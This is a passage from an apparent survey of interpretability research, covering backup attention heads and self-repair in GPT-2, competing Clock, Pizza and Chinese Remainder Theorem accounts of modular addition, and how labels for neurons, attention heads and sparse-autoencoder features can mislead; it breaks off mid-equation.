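Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing all three name movers at once and measuring the direct effects again. They replaced each name mover's output with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in this position but removes the information about which name it is. Eight other heads now had a direct effect above a 2% threshold. They labelled these heads backups, although only four behaved much like name movers.

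Gong and colleagues repeated the removal using zeros instead of averages. The table shows how much each set of heads directly contributed to the logit difference.

| Heads | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11, but the contribution of the other heads changed by slightly more, 1.16. Those heads include the negative name movers, so part of the recovery probably comes from weaker suppression of "Mary" rather than new support for it.

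### How the circuit looks under noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head across 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted prompt (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it in a clean prompt (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The gap of −2.281 comes from the interaction between L9H9 and the rest of the network, which makes up for most of the loss when it has the clean prompt. L9H9 therefore ranks 1st by denoising but 12th by noising. The four backup heads that resemble name movers fall further, from 4th–12th by denoising to 15th–128th by noising.

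Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high, L5H5 at 19. The corrupted prompts have no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone has little effect.

Noising sets of heads can also give misleading results. Noising all 144 heads did less damage than noising only the circuit's 26, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised.

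### Three backups that did not become more important

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changed the effects of heads L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 by at most 0.02. These heads had looked like backups because they behave like name movers and have smaller effects when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt. If they covered for the name movers, their effects should have grown when the name movers were removed.

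Neither reason for calling these heads backups was based on measuring whether their effects grew when the name movers were removed. The 2% threshold applied only to a head's effect after the removal, so a head that already contributed that much beforehand could pass. A negative interaction shows that a head overlaps with some other part of the network, but that part need not be the name movers.

Removing the name movers also can't change L9H0's input, because two of them are in the same layer as L9H0 and the third is in the next one. L9H0 therefore writes exactly the same output with or without them. These three heads are probably better described as weaker name movers that work alongside the main ones.

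Other backup heads did respond when the name movers were removed. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effects of L10H6 and L11H9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. The effect of L11H2 changed from −0.36, against the right answer, to 0.24, in favor of it.

### The Hydra effect and early explanations

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

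Researchers compared each layer's direct contribution to the top prediction with the effect of removing that layer. They expected the effect of removal to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on its output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its outputs on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers hardly changed.

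The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though the model's repair was only partial. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the repair, even though it trains a network to cope with missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues also noticed that late MLP layers lowered the top prediction's score, and lowered it less after the removal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified neurons that work this way and called the effect anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

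LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the output, can also cause self-repair. Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4), where the first number measures support for the right answer and one head supplies 1 of the 3. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives the answer a score of 0.6. Without the head, the stream is (2, 4), with a length of 4.47 and a score of 0.447. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.4. Rescaling therefore offsets about a quarter of the drop, even though every other component's output is the same.

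Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. McDougall and others had shown in 2023 that L10H7, an attention head in the IOI circuit, suppresses whichever word the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 suppresses it less.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues proposed in July 2026, gives each candidate u a score for a known set S of main components:

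growth(u) = E(effect of removing u when S is gone) − E(effect of removing u when S is present)

The effect is a list v of changes in the logits, one for each possible next word. Its size is

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the model's normal probability for word i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. The score doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer.

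With the three name movers as S, the method identified the labelled backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model. Using only the effect after removal gave 0.758, so the subtraction improves the AUROC. But only four of the eight labelled backups were among the method's top eight, and about six were in its top twenty. A perfect score would not clearly be better, because the labels include the three heads whose effects did not grow, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

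The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing the 16 closest matches gave an average AUROC of only 0.40. The choice of replacement value mattered much less, with AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.974 for zeros, averages, random samples and matched noise. When the researchers kept the LayerNorm divisors at their normal values, the backups retained 81% of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

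They also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the labelled backups were held instead and 0.27 when random heads were. This is good evidence that the selected heads' responses help preserve the answer.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across twelve tests involving four kinds of heads, the rank correlation between the score and measured repair averaged 0.12. Adding the selected heads completed a circuit for repeated text better than adding random heads in all eight other language models tested, but better than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

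### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much apparent repair comes instead from connections already active in the intact model, and that the size of the apparent repair depends on how far the ablation moves the removed component.

They start with two prompts that have opposite answers. If a component's activation is a on the first and a′ on the second, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a, then replacing it with v gives a dose of

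λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the first prompt's activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts' values, and −1 swaps in the value from the second prompt. The same ablation can have very different effects on two prompts. Suppose the activation is a = 3 on the first prompt and a′ = 1 on the second. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the first prompt, which is twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. On the second prompt, the dose is +2, which strengthens the normal signal.

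Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution of a later component r follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted effect on the right answer's margin is about −1.79 − 1.16λ, so the neuron lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 1.79 at the midpoint (λ = 0). An ablation study could count this change of 1.16 as repair, even though the neuron lowers the margin in both cases.

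They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured 81 later components, mostly individual neurons. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

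Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the straight line is only an approximation. It also fails at larger doses, where the response levels off.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an intervention on the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and measured the responses of ten heads in later layers. Seven heads responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7, which suppresses the current prediction, had the steepest slope at −0.886, followed by L11H2 at −0.127. L10H1 and L10H6 showed no clear response. L11H10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also controlled L10H7, which lies between L11H10 and the name movers.

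### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A head that supports "Mary" a little in the intact model and more after the name movers are removed also has a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, while Gong and colleagues would call it a backup. The factual question is whether some heads are inactive until the name movers fail, or whether they all respond in proportion to the lost signal.

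Gong and colleagues' own data favour a proportional response. As they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But this is an average over eight heads, and heads that switch on at different points could produce the same rise.

Their freezing test also doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Holding a counterweight at its normal output keeps its opposition to the answer at full strength, which weakens the answer just as preventing a backup from taking over would.

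The two studies conflict most clearly on L10H6. Gong and colleagues present it as a dormant backup whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012, within two standard errors of zero. Gong and colleagues also removed L10H0, but this can't change what L10H6 writes because the two heads are in the same layer. The studies also used different measures, with Gong and colleagues recording the direct contribution and Ahmad and colleagues the effect on the whole output.

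Zeroing and swapping may remove different information. After a swap, a name mover still outputs a name, though the wrong one, so a backup that responds when no name arrives would stay inactive. For a single neuron, zero always lies on the line through its two normal values, so zeroing can be described as a dose of the swap. But an attention head's output is a vector, and zero will usually lie off the line through its two normal outputs.

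An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling the two kinds of information independently. Let m be the midpoint of a name mover's outputs on two prompts with the names exchanged, let Δ be the difference between those outputs, and replace the head's output with

h = αm − (λ/2)Δ

Setting α = λ = 1 gives the normal output, α = 1 and λ = −1 gives a swap, and α = λ = 0 gives zero. Gong and colleagues reduced α and λ together, and Ahmad and colleagues changed only λ, so neither group changed α alone.

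The test should use the same name movers throughout, keep the LayerNorm divisors fixed, and record each backup's direct and total effects separately. If the dose account is complete, each backup's contribution should change steadily with λ and hardly at all with α. The effects of small changes to the name movers should also predict the effect of removing them. A true dormant backup's contribution would barely respond to small changes and then rise sharply as the changes grew, or it would respond when α falls. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a component, and L10H6 would be a good place to look for one.

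## Modular addition: one circular pattern, several proposed algorithms

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when it is small enough to examine every neuron. The best-studied case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

Researchers often choose a prime n, such as 59. For n = 59, the network receives one of 59² = 3,481 pairs and outputs a logit for each of the 59 possible answers.

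### Why trained networks put numbers on circles

A network starts with a random embedding for each number, and training adjusts it. PCA plots of the trained embeddings often show a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts this with a standard theory of trained classifiers, in which P classes end up equally far apart, which would take P − 1 dimensions instead of two.

A circle suits the task because counting past n − 1 leads back to 0. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/n, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock, n = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive hours are 30° apart. With n = 59 and k = 17, 0 and 1 are 17/59 of a turn apart, so the numbers form a circle but not in counting order.

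The circle of months came from word statistics, which favoured the slowest wave. In modular addition, all frequencies work equally well when n is prime, because multiplying every number by k only relabels them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simplified form of training that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that comes to dominate is the one whose random starting weights were largest and best aligned between the neuron's inputs and outputs. Networks usually end up with several circles of different frequencies.

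### The Clock algorithm: add the angles

Let α and β be the angles of the two inputs and γ the angle of a candidate answer c. For 8 + 6, the input angles are 240° and 180°, and they add up to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

A network works with coordinates, so it would have to use the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

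and then give each candidate the logit cos(α + β − γ), which is greatest when γ matches the sum. Nanda and others described this procedure in 2023 in a small transformer, and it became known as the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this, because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply vectors that also depend on the inputs.

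### The Pizza algorithm: average the points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed a procedure that doesn't need multiplication. The network averages the two points on the circle, which gives

midpoint = cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

On a clock face, the pairs 8 and 6, 9 and 5, and 12 and 2 all add up to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. The first two midpoints are in the direction of 7, and the third is in the direction of 1. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite pizza slices.

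The network has to treat the two ends of a line alike, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle. An MLP can do this approximately, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For 8 + 6, the simplest version of this calculation gives the point (0.32, 0.61), at an angle of about 63°. The nearest hour is 2, at 60°.

The logit for candidate c is then approximately

|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

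On a 12-hour clock, the first factor is |cos(π(a − b)/12)|. It is cos 30°, or about 0.87, for 8 + 6, and cos 90° = 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network that averages points on a single circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. Additional circles help, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

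### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which simply adds the two embeddings with equal weight. PCA showed circles in both, but the networks differed on other tests:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
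| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to either embedding affects a logit in the same way. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. A network that only uses the sum of the embeddings scores 100%. For the Clock formula, the similarity is cos(α − β), which averages to zero over all pairs. The ordinary transformer scores 33%, which is good evidence against simple averaging but doesn't match a perfect Clock either.

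Distance irrelevance tests for the Pizza factor, which depends only on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The Pizza formula scores 0. The Clock formula gives every correct answer the same logit, so its score would be 0/0. A high score therefore shows that the logits vary for some reason other than a − b, but it doesn't show that the network adds angles.

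Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75.5%. The Clock's share is high because the formulas are similar, with each explaining 8/π², or about 81%, of the other's variance. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) confirmed this figure on artificial logits in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. A network's fit to one formula therefore means little without its fit to the other. Here, the 99% fit is strong evidence that the constant-attention network produces Pizza logits.

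When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned constant attention into ordinary attention, the scores moved from the Pizza range to the Clock range. Wider networks switched at higher proportions of ordinary attention. These comparisons covered only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task. Others had embeddings that formed lines or Lissajous-like curves. Some of those networks may still have used circles, since PCA can mix two circles with nearly equal variance.

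### The same disc in both transformers

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two transformers run the same algorithm. They examined the first layer of MLP neurons, after attention but before ReLU. The activations there would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if it had only averaged the points.

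They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, recorded each neuron's value for all 3,481 pairs, and ran PCA on whole groups. In the group shown for each network, the points filled a disc, and two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

They also trained MLPs without attention. An MLP that received the sum of the embeddings produced the same disc. One that received the concatenated embeddings needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance. Its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where each pair of angles has its own point.

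Their theorem explains both shapes. Suppose that each neuron computes

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ)

before ReLU, where the phases φ and ψ are fixed for that neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, this becomes

(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ

so the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points and forms a disc. If the phases vary independently, the group depends on all four coordinates and forms a torus. The Clock's cos(α + β) can't arise in either case, because it contains products of the two numbers' coordinates and the assumed formula has none.

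The proof therefore rules out the Clock only where the formula describes the neurons accurately. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that it usually does in the first layer, across many architectures and training settings. In transformers with more layers, they had to add terms in a + b to the formula to describe neurons in the later layers.

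Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then surveyed 703 trained models to see how often the two phases match. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons had their strongest response at or near a = b. The points of strongest response were spread widely in the concatenated MLPs. On a scale where identical distributions score about 0, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.03, and each differed from the concatenated MLPs by 0.17 to 0.20.

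They also counted the holes in the activations of networks with one to three layers. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles later. The concatenated MLPs went directly from a torus to a circle.

### How the phases affect the output

In networks that add the embeddings, He and colleagues found that a neuron with phase φ on both inputs has an output weight proportional to cos(γ + 2φ) for candidate c. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but the phases are spread evenly around the circle and much of the noise cancels. If we average the contributions of ReLU neurons over all phases, the result is exactly

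(2/3π) · |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

This is the Pizza formula, up to a constant. A disc with evenly spread phases therefore produces Pizza logits.

If φ and ψ vary independently and the output phase is φ + ψ, the same calculation gives

(4/3π²) · cos(α + β − γ)

The factor that depends on a − b averages out, leaving the Clock formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proved that networks with such phases answer correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as they get wider. A torus network can therefore produce Clock logits even though it has no attention and never explicitly multiplies the coordinates.

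This could explain the results of Sager and colleagues, who trained MLPs on concatenated inputs modulo 31. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for all the training methods they checked. Adding Pizza terms to a fitted sum of Clock terms explained at most 0.0012 more of the logit variance, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. This is good evidence that these networks don't use the Pizza algorithm. But a torus network would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the networks add angles as Nanda and others described.

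### What the ordinary transformer does

The disc in the ordinary transformer is strong evidence against the original Clock account, in which attention does the multiplication. But the disc doesn't explain the network's other scores. A pure disc with evenly spread phases should give a distance irrelevance near 0, whereas the network scored 0.85.

One possible explanation is that its phases don't match exactly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found slightly more neurons with unequal phases under ordinary attention than under constant attention. They also found some first-layer neurons in ordinary transformers that combine the assumed formula with a second wave that depends on a + b. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, so it may do a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

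These extra signals could matter even if they are in the less than 1% of variance outside the disc. One could test this directly by keeping only the disc part of the ordinary transformer's first-layer activations and running the rest of the network. If distance irrelevance stayed near 0.85, the difference from the Pizza network would have to come from the later layers. If it fell towards 0.17, the difference would come from the small part outside the disc.

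The gradients are harder to interpret because they describe how the output would change if an embedding moved to a position that doesn't correspond to any number. Two networks could therefore have the same activations for all 3,481 pairs but different gradients.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated gradient symmetry, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100. The scores of the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither this test nor distance irrelevance can always tell them apart. They conclude that the transformers are very close on every measure. This conclusion is too strong, because the difference between the gradient-symmetry scores was 0.77 on the scale used for the phases, and they label it "very strong" in their own table.

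### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose an algorithm that would cover all these networks. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo n into smaller ones when n has factors with no common divisor. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can work out 8 + 6 on the clock from two remainders:

- Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 0 = 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11.
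- Modulo 4, the sum is 0 + 2 = 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10.

Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

A prime such as 59 can't be split up this way. But a neuron with a particular frequency responds to a range of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One circle leaves several plausible answers, and each further circle favours a different set. The network adds the evidence:

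logit(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

with one term for each frequency f. Only the correct answer makes every term equal to 1.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, their bound implies that, with at least 90% probability, five random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer. Earlier studies had found three to seven frequencies in networks with trained embeddings.

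The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically. Networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the cosets are exact. This preference is the most distinctive evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since neither the Clock nor the Pizza account predicts it. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings don't follow the logarithmic pattern and use about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or trained embeddings reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

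A wave is positive on a continuous part of its circle, so almost any ReLU neuron that receives a single wave is active on an approximate coset. The proposed algorithm therefore fits Clock, Pizza and torus networks equally well and can't help decide between them.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the way a network combines two numbers on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy, which they compare to a search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. McCracken and colleagues write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features their algorithm uses. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings.

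The claim about the disc does conflict with Zhong and colleagues' account, because it concerns how the two transformers combine numbers on one circle. In a shorter paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both transformers contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence so far, but the two networks could still differ in how much they rely on each.

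The claim that the disc and the torus are also the same solution is less convincing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the shapes as members of one family because adding the two points turns a torus into a disc. But the addition loses information. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have separate points on the torus but share a point on the disc.

Zhong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and research from 2026 uses both accounts. Sager and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm. They say two networks use the same algorithm if both do the same kind of periodic calculation, even when one spreads it over an effective 154 of 256 neurons and the other over 254.

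*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) adopts the unified account and uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will cause errors. Attacks restricted to a network's own frequencies worked about as well as standard attacks with full access to the network, and attacks transferred better between networks that shared frequencies. Knowing the frequencies was enough for these predictions, but predicting which pairs will be hardest for a network also requires knowing how it combines the numbers, because opposite pairs are a problem for averaging but not for adding angles.

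## Neurons, attention heads and learned features whose labels mislead

A modular-addition network has so few possible inputs that researchers could record every neuron's response to all of them, but nobody can do this for a language model. To label a neuron in a language model, a researcher usually runs the model on a large collection of text, reads the few passages that activate the neuron most, and names what they have in common. If the neuron is active on 1 million of 100 million tokens, a label based on the top 20 examples ignores the other 999,980. To label an attention head, the researcher usually looks at which tokens get the most weight.

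Sparse autoencoders can have tens of thousands of features or more, so a language model usually writes and scores their labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mainly used a scoring method called fuzzing. The scoring model receives a label and some passages with marked tokens, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The result is an AUROC, so a useless label scores about 0.5.

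### Labels that hold only on the inspected text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how a neuron's label can mislead. They chose a neuron in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset shared a different one.

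A neuron that responds to two things can get a different label from each dataset. Suppose its activation rises by 1 if a sentence is a question and by 1 if it mentions money. In a collection of questions, the sentences that activate it most will be those about money, so the label will be "money". In a collection of financial news, they will be the questions, so the label will be "questions". Each label correctly describes what varies within one dataset.

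Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, which cover only narrow slices of English. A direction may correspond to a concept everywhere, only within one dataset, or only in a small region of activation space. They recommend repeating the inspection on several datasets.

Labels for attention heads can fail in the same way. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined heads in the language model GPT-J on prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The most influential heads attended mainly to the example answers. Several of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens, although their attention to the answers resembled that of induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

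Automatic labels are often too broad. The labelling model's description of one feature in Pythia-6.9B covers economic concepts, development, business, growth and progress. All three sample passages that Heap and colleagues print for this feature contain the phrase "Economic Development", so they don't show whether the feature responds to the whole subject or to little more than that phrase.

A label can score well even when the feature responds to something much narrower. Suppose a feature activates on one token in 100,000, while its label fits one in 50. On a test with 100 active tokens and 100 random inactive ones, someone following the label would accept all the active tokens and about two of the inactive ones, which is 99% accuracy. In ordinary text, though, about 2,000 tokens would fit the label for every one that activated the feature. A better test would include inactive tokens that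 fit the label, such as "growth" or "business".

### Real patterns that don't drive the behaviour

A label can also describe a unit correctly on all text and still be a poor guide to what the network relies on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied this with class selectivity, which is high for a unit that responds to one class of input, such as cats, much more than to the rest:

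selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, so a researcher might label it a cat detector. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task. A clear label is therefore not evidence that a unit is important. Selective units may still contribute to the task, because redundancy may hide their role.

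The same question arises for induction heads. Prompts like the antonym prompt rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by their copying behaviour and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. But plain copying can't complete the antonym prompt, because the answer, "slow", doesn't appear in it.

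Function-vector (FV) heads are another candidate. To find them, researchers first compute a head's average output ā over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the example answers, giving a prompt such as "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", and replace the head's output with ā:

FV score = f(shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − f(shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's output for the correct answer. Adding together the average outputs of the best heads gives a function vector. Inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples of them.

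Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the typical induction head ranked similarly on FV score.

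This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading, because some of the best induction heads also have fairly high FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of FV heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

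Earlier ablations had suggested a larger role for induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing a small share of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such results came from induction heads that also behave like FV heads. The choice of tasks may also help explain the difference, since copying should help more with repeated patterns than with antonyms.

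More of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is defined. The 2022 work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in models of about 3 billion parameters. So the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can be roughly right if the term means predicting later text better, but wrong if it means learning a task from examples.

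### How the two kinds of head are related

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and FV heads after about 16,000. Many eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction helps the model learn the better function vector (FV) mechanism, after which the model partly abandons induction. This doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that FV heads might combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their other functions develop. They think this fits the evidence less well, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance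 a lot.

Later evidence suggests that models can learn from examples without developing much induction first. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models without rewarding them for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Even so, individual heads may well change from one role to the other in ordinary training.

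"Function vector (FV) head" is a rather coarse label. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that removing FV heads hurt translation of word lists about as much as removing "concept induction" heads, which copy a word's meaning. But patching the FV heads' activations into another prompt changed the language of the answer, while patching in the concept heads' activations changed its meaning. The model needs both kinds of head to translate, which is why removing them didn't reveal their different roles.

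Some attention heads that respond to the task make the right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the example answers in two rule-learning tasks. Of the heads with clear effects, 54 supported the right answer and 27 opposed it, counting a head once for each task. Setting the opposing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability margin for the right answer by 0.25, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged.

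In that case the model chose correctly between two possible answers only 54.6% of the time, so these heads were part of a computation that barely worked. Their roles also depended on the task. As a group, heads that opposed the right answer on one of the rule tasks supported it on an antonym task.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether the usual tests of SAE labels can distinguish a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained token embeddings, and in others they randomised those too. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors.

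The label scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, while the control was near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The label scores did differ between trained and random models at the smallest sizes, but the gap shrank as the models grew. In 2023, Bricken and others had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

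Random weights leave much of the input's structure intact. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

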